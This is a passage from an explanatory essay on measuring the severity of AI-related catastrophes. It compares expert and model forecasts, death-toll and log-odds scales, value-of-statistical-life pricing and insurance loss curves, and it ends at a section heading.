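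The 6% estimate is three times the 2% estimate, but the four models' own estimates differ by a factor of five. Their probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so one of the four is below the median expert's estimate. The wording doesn't explain the gap between the 6% and the 2% either, because LEAP's version is easier to satisfy if ordinary deaths count, which should make its probability higher.

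The Forecasting Research Institute argues that forecasts by AI models deserve some trust because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, on the institute's forecasting benchmark. This is evidence of general forecasting skill, but no one can score a prediction about 2050 yet, and no catastrophe of this size has occurred in modern times for forecasters to practice on.

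Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. For 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the same range was 0% to 70%. The models' answers may cluster because the models learn from much of the same text, not because they reached the same conclusion independently. The 10% in the title and AIRO's 6% refer to different outcomes, since an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

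Experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. This makes the "AI-caused" figures less definite than they appear. For example, forecasters may reasonably disagree about whether AI caused a nuclear war that leaders started after an AI system gave a false warning.

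*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the 2022 tournament's forecasts of risks from all causes by 2100. The median expert in fields related to these risks gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

### What a single cut-off hides

A forecast of "at least 10% killed" groups the war in case C with the near-total disaster in case D and with extinction. Suppose there is a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. The expected number of deaths is 49 million if every such catastrophe would kill exactly 10% of humanity and 492 million if every one would kill everybody, and AIRO's headline figure is compatible with either.

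Forecasts with a second cut-off suggest that this matters more for AI than for other dangers. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports that in September 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of one that causes near-extinction. Near-extinction here means a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. These figures imply that about 55% of AI catastrophes would cause near-extinction. The chances for the category "other risks" were 1.52% and 0.13%, which imply about 9%.

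These ratios are rough because different people may have answered each question. On a separate Metaculus question, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will cut the population by 95% or more. By either estimate, much of the probability above the 10% threshold is for outcomes far above it.

Near-extinction cut-offs have the same problem. A 95% loss today would leave 410 million people, almost as many as were alive before the Black Death. The tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors is 82,000 times lower. Forecasts that use these two definitions shouldn't appear in the same column of a table.

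A high cut-off also gives no detail about smaller disasters. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI harms would reach a threshold of 50 deaths by 2050, and a 2% chance that they would reach 10% of humanity. These thresholds are more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything reached 10%. If they are right, much of the risk lies between the two thresholds, in a range that neither question describes.

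People also confuse cut-offs when they report one another's views. In announcing AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes a 25% chance of human extinction to Dario Amodei. In the 2025 Axios article it links to, Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

### The log-odds scale

Instead of adding more cut-offs, we can use a continuous scale that spreads out the worst outcomes. Statisticians often convert a proportion into log-odds, which here means the logarithm of the number killed divided by the number of survivors:

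log-odds = log₁₀(killed ÷ survivors)

The base-10 logarithm of the ratio of deaths to survivors equals Richardson's magnitude for the deaths minus the logarithm of the number of survivors. One step up means about ten times as many deaths when few people die, because the number of survivors hardly changes. When nearly everyone dies, the number of deaths hardly changes, so a step up means about a tenth as many survivors.

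| Share killed | Survivors | Logarithm of deaths | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.118 billion | 7.914 | −1.996 |
| 10% | 7.38 billion | 8.914 | −0.954 |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 9.613 | 0 |
| 90% | 820 million | 9.868 | 0.954 |
| 99% | 82 million | 9.909 | 1.996 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 9.914 | 4.000 |
| 100% | None | 9.914 | No finite value |

When the share of the population killed rises from 90% to 99.99%, the base-10 logarithm of deaths rises by only 0.046, while the base-10 log-odds rise by 3.046. Using log-odds therefore removes the compression at the top of Richardson's scale, which is based on the logarithm of deaths.

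The log-odds scale introduces a different distortion by giving similar weight to very different numbers of deaths. Going from 10% killed to 50% adds 3.28 billion deaths and raises the log-odds by 0.954, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 74 million deaths and raises them by 1.004. If the scale is meant to measure moral badness, anyone who counts every death equally will think this is badly wrong. It is more reasonable as a measure of the threat to recovery, since the second change reduces the survivors from 82 million to 8.2 million. But we have no evidence that each tenfold fall in survivors is equally serious, and the scale treats them that way only because it is logarithmic.

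At extinction the formula divides by zero. Treating the result as infinite severity would give any policy with the slightest chance of extinction an infinite expected severity, so a one-in-a-billion chance would score the same as a certainty. It would also put an infinite gap between extinction and an outcome with one survivor, which has log-odds of 9.914. In practice those two outcomes hardly differ, because a lone survivor cannot rebuild humanity.

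A common fix is to add a small number to both the number killed and the number of survivors. Adding 1 to each gives extinction a score of 9.914, which is 7.9 above case D. Adding 5,000, to match the tournament's limit, gives it 6.215, which is 4.2 above case D. The gap between 99% and 100% therefore depends on which number the analyst adds. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this gap is the most important one because extinction would prevent future generations from existing, but a formula that counts only people alive at the time leaves those generations out.

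### The seven test cases

| Case | Share killed | Log-odds | At least 10 million deaths | At least 10% killed | At least 25% killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 0.000004% | −7.437 | No | No | No |
| B. Epidemic | 0.24% | −2.612 | Yes | No | No |
| C. War | 10% | −0.954 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 99% | 1.996 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E. Extinction | 100% | No finite value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
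| F. Lasting loss of influence | 0% | No finite value | No | No | No |
| G. Lasting misery | 0% | No finite value | No | No | No |

Each cut-off divides the cases at a different place, but none separates D from E. Case C just misses LEAP's threshold if only the war's victims count, but easily exceeds it if ordinary deaths over the five years also count.

The log-odds scale separates A, B, C and D by 1.7 to 4.8 steps each and places extinction beyond them all. It treats F and G as the mildest outcomes possible, because when nobody is killed the formula takes the logarithm of zero and the result falls without limit. Adding 1 to each number gives both cases −9.914, which is still below the cyberattack. Dividing by population does not help to grade outcomes in which nobody dies, and AIRO covers human disempowerment in a separate question.

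## Lost output and the value of a statistical life

A ranking by death toll or population share counts the 300 deaths from the cyberattack in case A but leaves out its $200 billion in losses. Economists can include both by expressing all harm in money, but they must decide which economic losses to count and what dollar value to assign to each death.

### What "economic loss" can mean

An economic loss may be the value of property that a disaster destroys, the output that an economy fails to produce in one year, or the present value of all the output it will ever fail to produce. (Present value is what future sums are worth today, after a discount for each year of waiting.)

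Estimates of lost output from the same disaster can differ greatly depending on how long recovery takes. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a disaster cuts it by 10%, or $12 trillion a year. If we discount future losses at 4% and ignore growth, the total loss is about $12 trillion if output recovers after one year, $53 trillion if it recovers after five, and $300 trillion if it never recovers. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, estimates that in past disasters a later recovery reversed about half of the fall in consumption. If half of the lost output returned after five years, the loss in this example would be $177 trillion.

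Adding property damage to lost output can count the same harm twice. A factory is worth roughly what its future production will earn, so its price already includes the profits its owners lose when it burns down.

### The 10% rule for economic disasters

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) define an economic disaster as a peak-to-trough fall of at least 10% in a country's per-person output or consumer spending. They found 152 output disasters in 36 countries and 95 consumption disasters in 24. The average fall was 21–22% and lasted about three and a half years.

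The cut-off strongly affects the count. Robert Barro's 2006 study used 15% and found only 60 disasters in 35 countries, although its data also differed. Barro and Ursúa wanted to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets, and they say including smaller disasters makes only a modest difference to that question. Their choice of 10% therefore has little to do with how much people suffer.

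Output and consumption can also move in opposite directions, so output alone can place a wartime disaster after the war has ended. British consumer spending per person fell by 17% in each world war, but output rose because the government was buying weapons. Output then fell by 19% after the first war and 15% after the second. In the United States, output per person fell by 16% as the country demobilised after 1945, while consumption did not fall.

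Case A is far too small to count under the 10% rule. Its $200 billion in losses is 0.17% of world output and about 0.6% of US output. It would qualify only if the losses fell mainly on a country with output below $2 trillion.

A bigger problem, shown by the epidemic in case B and the war in case C, is that the rule uses output *per person*, and deaths reduce both output and the number of people who share it. If output falls in proportion to population, neither case qualifies as a disaster. A real war on the scale of case C would almost certainly qualify, because it would also destroy factories and trade. In Barro and Ursúa's data, the average output disaster of the Second World War was a fall of 36%. But the war would then qualify because of that destruction, and its 820 million deaths would add nothing to the measured fall. If the rule used total output instead, the war would be exactly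 at the threshold and the epidemic would count as a fall of 0.24%.

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 is the best modern test of how deaths alone affect output. Martin and Pindyck (2020) conclude in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that it had little effect on output or on survivors' consumption. Barro and Ursúa suspect that it contributed to the sharp contractions around 1920 and 1921. Either way, the change in output is a poor guide to how many people died.

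### How economists put a price on a death

To include deaths directly, economists use the **value of a statistical life** (VSL), which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives a simple example. Each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so on average one of them will die. Each would pay $900 to remove the risk. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death:

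VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

The $9 million is the value the group places on small changes in risk, not a sum for which any member has agreed to die. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, likewise describes its figures as what people will pay for small reductions in risk.

Researchers usually estimate these payments from behaviour, such as the extra wages workers require for dangerous jobs. Martin and Pindyck report estimates from 3 to 10 times lifetime income, with an average of about 7. Soldiers' decisions to re-enlist imply a VSL of $3–4 million, while the prices of used cars with and without airbags imply $9–11 million.

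The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from inflation and higher real incomes, so comparisons of disasters from different years should use the same year's figure throughout.

At $14.2 million per death, the $200 billion loss in case A is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. Adding these to the 300 people the cyberattack killed would move it from level 3 to level 5 on Caldera and Wirasinghe's scale.

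### The flood and the tsunami again

Putting a price on deaths can also settle whether the 2013 Alberta flood ($5.7 billion of damage and four deaths) was worse than the 2004 tsunami in Sri Lanka ($1.32 billion and over 35,000 deaths). Caldera and Wirasinghe add that the flood affected 100,000 people but injured nobody, while the tsunami affected more than a million, injured 23,000 and left 48,000 homeless.

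If we count only damage and deaths and ignore inflation, the tsunami is worse than the flood when a death is valued at more than about $125,000. At $14.2 million per death, the tsunami's total is $498 billion, about 87 times the flood's $5.8 billion.

This calculation uses the US VSL for Sri Lankan deaths, but VSL depends on what people can pay, so estimates for poor countries are lower. The US figure is 165 times US output per person, which Gilson (2026) puts at about $86,000. Sri Lanka's output per person in 2004 was about $1,000, so the same multiple gives $165,000 per death. This reduces the tsunami's total to $7.1 billion, about 1.2 times the flood's. With these values, one Canadian death counts as much as about 50 Sri Lankan deaths.

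Some estimates narrow this gap. Martin and Pindyck cite research in which a 10% rise in income raises VSL by only 5–6%. Economists can also give extra weight to a poor person's dollar, because it goes toward more important things. If a dollar's importance falls in exact proportion as income rises, the weights cancel the differences in VSL and every death counts equally. Within a country, governments often count deaths equally by using one average VSL for everyone. No such average is standard worldwide, so an analyst who grades a global catastrophe in dollars has to choose one.

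### Why the price fails for the largest disasters

Multiplying $14.2 million by 8.2 billion people gives about $116,000 trillion, or 970 years of world output. Adjusting each country's VSL for its income lowers the total to 165 years of output. Martin and Pindyck find a similar mismatch within the United States. At the VSL they use, the population is worth about $3,000 trillion, but the present value of US output over the next 40 years is about $800 trillion.

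These totals show that the price of a small risk cannot be scaled up indefinitely, not that people overvalue their lives. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a person would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Scaled up in proportion, the price of removing a 10% risk would be $1.42 million, which is more than most people own. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues (2018) that puts the VSL at $8.4 million but the most a person would pay to escape certain death at $447,000.

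The answer also depends on whether we ask what people would pay to avoid death or what they would accept to die. Their wealth limits what they can pay, but many would not accept any sum to die. A whole society also cannot buy safety as one person can, because someone who faces a rare danger can spend many years' earnings on protection that other people produce, while humanity has only its own output to spend.

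### Turning deaths into lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck avoid adding up VSLs. They ask what permanent cut in everyone's consumption would be as bad as a disaster that kills a fraction *f* of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged:

equivalent cut = 1 − [1 + *s*(*η* − 1)*f*]^(−1/(*η* − 1))

Here *s* is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *s* = 7 and *η* = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/(1 + 7*f*). A disaster that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% cut.

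The formula gives believable answers for moderate death tolls but not for extreme ones. When everyone dies, the equivalent cut is 88%, so under the model, a 90% cut in consumption counts as worse than extinction. The average American consumed about $41,000 in 2017, and an 88% cut would leave about $5,100 a year. Billions of people live on less and clearly don't think they would be better off dead. The equivalent cut for extinction also depends on *η*, falling to 64% when *η* is raised from 2 to 4.

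Martin and Pindyck use the model mainly to estimate how much consumption society should give up every year to prevent pandemics. In their milder scenario, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. Society would give up about 10% of its consumption to remove this threat, or 18% if pandemics were twice as frequent. These percentages combine severity with probability, so only the equivalent cut measures severity alone.

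The 4% death rate is probably too high for a scenario described as roughly matching the past century. The rate is based on US deaths in 1918–1919, but the usual estimate of 675,000 deaths is about 0.65% of the population at the time. Reducing *s* from 7 to 3 also roughly halves the willingness to pay.

Regardless of these figures, people would pay less to prevent two kinds of catastrophe together than the sum of what they would pay to prevent each one alone. Adding up separate prices for AI disasters, pandemics and financial crises will therefore overstate what society would pay to be safe from all of them.

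### Trading growth against extinction

AI could make people much richer as well as kill them, and a money scale can set one against the other. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by *g* and carries a probability *δ* (delta) of killing everyone. Society should stop at the level of consumption *c*\* where

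*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

In this equation, *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 for the United States today, based on a life-year worth $250,000 and annual consumption of about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. Since *v* is below 10, society should use the AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, and society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10.

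How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (equivalent to *η* = 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Doubling the yearly risk to 2% makes *g*/*δ* only 5, so society should never start. Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

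Jones's second model includes an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With *η* = 2, society should accept a risk of at most 7%, because even infinite consumption adds only limited wellbeing. If the AI also halves the death rate from other causes, the maximum acceptable risk rises to 30%.

Both models treat extinction as a finite loss, so a large enough benefit can always justify some risk of it. Jones points out that the models treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse than this equivalence implies, and Jones accepts that their view would justify more caution.

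In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much money to spend on making AI safer. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US output per person. The best share of output to spend, *x*, satisfies

*x*/(1 − *x*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

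where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the value of remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. Jones's central estimate is that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output each year for a decade. The average across 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

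A 1% risk is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 risk in the VSL example, so this calculation also applies a price for small risks to a much larger one. But the conclusion that spending should be large is fairly robust to that error. Halving the value of life still leaves the central estimate at 8.3%.

### The seven test cases

| Case | Output per person falls by 10%? | Deaths priced at $14.2 million each | Equivalent cut in consumption, from deaths alone |
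|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | No | $4.3 billion | 0.00003% |
| B. Epidemic | Not from deaths alone | $284 trillion | 1.7% |
| C. War | Not from deaths alone | $11,600 trillion | 41% |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | Not from deaths alone | $115,300 trillion | 87.4% |
| E. Extinction | Undefined, as nobody is left | $116,400 trillion | 87.5% |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | No, and it may rise | None | None |
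| G. Lasting misery | Depends on the economy | None | None |

Pricing each death at the same amount gives the same continuum as a death toll, with cases D and E 1% apart. Unlike a death toll, a dollar total can include other losses, which raise case A from $4.3 billion to $204 billion. Martin and Pindyck's equivalent cut varies little among the largest death tolls, because it cannot exceed 88% however many people die.

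Case F may look like a boom in economic data, because its people are rich and their output and consumption could grow for centuries after they lose control of their future. In principle, economists could also put a monetary value on this loss by asking people how much they would pay to prevent it. But VSL estimates rely on real choices about jobs and cars, and nobody buys small reductions in the risk of permanent disempowerment, so researchers would have to rely on surveys about an outcome that nobody has experienced.

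### Why institutions use money, and what could replace it

Money is a practical measure because many institutions can act on nothing else. A finance ministry sets budgets in money, and a court awards damages in it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Pricing works well for events like case A, where someone will have to pay for the losses and insurers already have detailed models for estimating them. It works much less well for extinction, after which nobody could make a claim.

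Another way to compare deaths is to count the life-years lost. An epidemic that kills 20 million people who each had 10 years left to live destroys 200 million life-years, while one that kills 20 million young adults with 50 years left destroys a billion. The two epidemics are equally severe when measured by death toll or by a uniform VSL.

Regulators have struggled to weight lives by age. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the policy in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that the approach had "no sound rationale".

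Health economists also adjust life-years for illness, so a year in poor health counts for less than one in good health. The wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is a broader measure, equal to one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Unlike a death toll or an output figure, it includes the misery in case G. The world average is about 5.5, so if everyone fell to 1, humanity would lose about 37 billion wellbeing-years every year.

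Whether case G is worse than extinction depends on the level at which life stops being worth living, and researchers disagree about where that level lies. In case G, each person loses 4.5 points a year. If the level is 0, extinction is worse, because each person loses 5.5 points a year. If it is 2, each person loses only 3.5 points through extinction, so case G is worse.

Wellbeing-years don't solve the problem of case F. If people who have lost all influence over their future are as satisfied as before, they have lost no wellbeing-years. An analyst who thinks they have still lost something important needs to measure their control as well as their satisfaction.

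## Insurance loss curves

To set a premium for disaster insurance, insurers need to know how likely a loss of each size is. Past claims provide little information about rare disasters, so insurers simulate thousands of possible years and add up the losses in each one. They summarise the results in an **exceedance curve**, which gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large.

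### A small example

Suppose only five AI-related events can cause large losses, and at most one of them happens in any year. All the figures are invented. The fourth event is the cyberattack in case A.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give harmful advice and customers sue | 10% | $1 billion | 15.5% | $0.1 billion |
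| A large AI provider goes offline for days | 4% | $5 billion | 5.5% | $0.2 billion |
| AI agents corrupt the records of many banks | 1% | $40 billion | 1.5% | $0.4 billion |
| Cyberattack (case A) | 0.4% | $200 billion | 0.5% | $0.8 billion |
| An AI-assisted attack halts payments worldwide | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion |

The fourth column is the exceedance curve. Each figure is the event's own chance plus the chances of all the more expensive events. For $40 billion, that is 1% + 0.4% + 0.1% = 1.5%.

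Verisk, a company that sells catastrophe models, explains in its guide *Combining Loss Metrics* how to get the same curve from simulated years. The modeller ranks the years from largest loss to smallest and divides each rank by the number of years. In 10,000 simulated years, the five events would produce about ten losses of $1 trillion and 40 of $200 billion. The 50th-largest loss is therefore $200 billion, and the probability of a loss at least that large in a given year is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Insurers call this the one-in-200-year loss, although it could happen two years in a row. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss.

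The **average annual loss** is the expected value of the whole curve, as Verisk's *What Is AAL?* defines it. Here it is the sum of the last column, $2.5 billion. A third measure, which Verisk's *Tail value at risk* describes, averages the one-in-200-year loss with every loss ranked above it:

(10 × $1,000 billion + 40 × $200 billion) ÷ 50 = $360 billion

The average of the worst 50 years is steadier than the one-in-200-year loss. If the yearly chance of the cyberattack were 0.39% instead of 0.4%, the one-in-200-year loss would drop to $40 billion, but the average would fall only to $357 billion. Real models contain thousands of events, so their curves have smaller jumps.

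Modellers can rank years by their largest single event or by their total losses. The choice matters when AI causes many small harms. If AI systems cause a thousand separate $10 million accidents in a year, the largest event is $10 million but the year's total is $10 billion. Modellers who use the total do not have to decide whether the accidents count as one catastrophe.

Only the loss column measures severity, because the other measures mix in probability.

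With enough events, the curve shows losses as a continuum from a single lawsuit to a global crisis, with no point marking where catastrophes begin. Insurers use "catastrophe" for much smaller events than researchers on global catastrophes do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts insurers' usual threshold at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where the curve goes flat

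An insurer's losses stop growing long before the damage does, because each policy has a limit and an insurer that runs out of capital can't pay more claims. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. A slightly more generous assumption is that insurers can pay up to $50 billion for any of the five events.

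| Measure | Full loss | Insurers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $2.5 billion | $0.95 billion |
| One-in-200-year loss | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $360 billion | $50 billion |
| The same average if the payments attack costs $100 trillion | $20.2 trillion | $50 billion |

The insurers' figures would stay the same if the worst event cost a hundred times more, so they don't distinguish a trillion-dollar loss from extinction. Trout and colleagues write that "no institution can insure extinction risks", but they think that insuring smaller, related risks might help control the risk of extinction.

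The limits on AI insurance policies are much lower than $50 billion. Trout and colleagues report limits in the tens of millions of dollars for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover, though this figure was disputed. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available.

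*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk, including a bounded maximum loss and independent losses. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million and each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $250 million. If every customer relies on the same AI model, and claims arise only from a fault that harms them all at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

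Dependence on a few models is a realistic concern, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this dependence was the clearest new obstacle to insurance. They judged other difficult risks, such as deliberate deception about AI products, to be familiar problems in a new setting.

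Governments can extend cover beyond what private insurers can afford. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government pays most of a terrorist attack's insured losses above a threshold. But once insured losses for a year pass $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything for the excess. The program also wouldn't cover an AI accident, because it covers only terrorism.

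AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI developers with weaker safety practices would pay higher interest. The bonds would also raise the limit on covered losses, but only by the amount buyers invested.

### AI exclusions

Insurers can also remove AI losses from their policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

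In January 2026, Verisk introduced standard exclusions that any insurer using its policy forms can adopt. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions apply to machine-learning systems that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The law firm Fenwick says the new exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* reported in July 2026 that filings for exclusions were increasing, but that nobody would know how widely insurers use them until policies came up for renewal.

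An exclusion distorts an insurer's curve more than a policy limit does, because an excluded trillion-dollar loss appears as zero rather than as a smaller loss. Insurers' curves also often omit losses that the insurers might have to pay. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

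To learn about losses above the ceiling, analysts have to estimate the full damage from hypothetical events. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called for formal AI catastrophe scenarios with estimates of one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year losses. The closest published equivalents are two scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and neither is about AI.

| Scenario | Source | Estimated loss |
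|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a major payments system | Lloyd’s (2023) | $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the US |
| Human pandemic | Lloyd’s (2024) | $13.6 trillion worldwide over five years, with a range of $7.3–41.7 trillion |
| AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage | Trout and colleagues | Several trillion dollars of US output over five years |

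These are estimates of lost output, not of insurance claims. Lloyd's *Research methodology* describes a model that compares the economy after a shock with its expected growth over five years. Such a model doesn't put a price on deaths. At the US value of a statistical life, the 20 million deaths in case B would be valued at $284 trillion, almost seven times the loss in Lloyd's most extreme pandemic scenario.

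The last row of the table describes a worst case in which the damage spreads because insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors pull out. Trout and colleagues point to the aftermath of September 11, when the terrorism insurance market collapsed and construction projects stalled until the government intervened. If they are right, a policy limit that protects an insurer's finances could make the disaster worse for everyone else.

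In August 2026, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed a way to price AI risks, modelled on the terrorism data call, an exercise that US insurers already complete. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and asks insurers to estimate the total loss and how it would be divided between them and the government. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond.

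The 2024 scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta containing radioactive caesium. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the instructions, which specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Insurers could assume that medical expenses were the only losses for injured workers. That makes the answers easier to add up, but it leaves out most of a family's losses from an injury or death.

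In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury told insurers to assume cloud service would return within a week. Carpenter cites an estimate of more than $240 billion for an attack on nuclear power plants, well over the terrorism programme's $100 billion ceiling. The programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run, so Carpenter thinks a version for AI would be worth trying even if its estimates were rough.

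### Is the precision false?

Critics object that a curve drawn without any loss history makes invented numbers look like measurements. The objection applies to the five-event example, because nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack that halts payments worldwide, and the table's 0.1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 0.01%, the average annual loss is $1.6 billion and the one-in-200-year loss is $40 billion. At 1%, they rise to $11.5 billion and $1 trillion.

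Cyber insurance still has the same problem after two decades on the market. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) concludes that credible estimates of the one-in-200 loss need more research. It puts that loss at 25 times the mean in the cyber data, compared with about 20 times for windstorms and floods and 30 for earthquakes. On this measure, cyber losses are no more extreme than disasters that insurers already cover. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) examines how errors in a model's form or inputs lead insurers to charge the wrong premiums.

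AI risk may be harder to model than cyber risk because AI changes so fast. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so any loss record will soon be out of date. They suggest that insurers rely on tests of current systems instead.

Defenders reply that insurers have started without data before. Carpenter notes that insuring against terrorism seemed a lost cause in late 2001 but is now a thriving business. This shows that insurers will sell cover when the government shares the largest losses, but the accuracy of their estimates remains untested because the United States has not had another attack on the scale of September 11. Nuclear power is a better precedent, although reactors change much more slowly than AI models. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers were rating nuclear incidents accurately by the 1970s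 despite having very little data, and attribute this partly to extensive inspections by the insurers' own engineers.

The other defence is that leaving an event off the curve also assigns it a number, which is zero. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. If only the two cheapest events in the example had ever happened, an analyst who relied on history would put the average annual loss at $0.3 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group and puts the assumptions on paper, where others can correct them. For example, someone who thinks cloud service would take a month to return can recalculate the loss from the 2026 scenario. Events that nobody has imagined stay off the curve, so even a carefully built curve may leave out the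 worst ones.

The objection about missing history applies much more to probabilities than to estimates of severity. In a data call, insurers estimate what an event would cost if it happened, and they know a good deal about the cost of ruined buildings and interrupted business, whatever the cause. Their experience is less useful for disasters that spread worldwide and set off others, and Carpenter accepts that an AI programme might have to grow far beyond the present one. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues in a comment to the Treasury that the terrorism programme doesn't even suit cyber risk, and that cyber risk needs a separate federal scheme.

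Carpenter also expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That would require insurers to estimate probabilities as well as losses, as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose. If insurers estimated only losses, a far-fetched scenario could look more alarming, because it would have an official dollar figure but no indication of how unlikely it was.

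## Thresholds that accept either deaths or dollars

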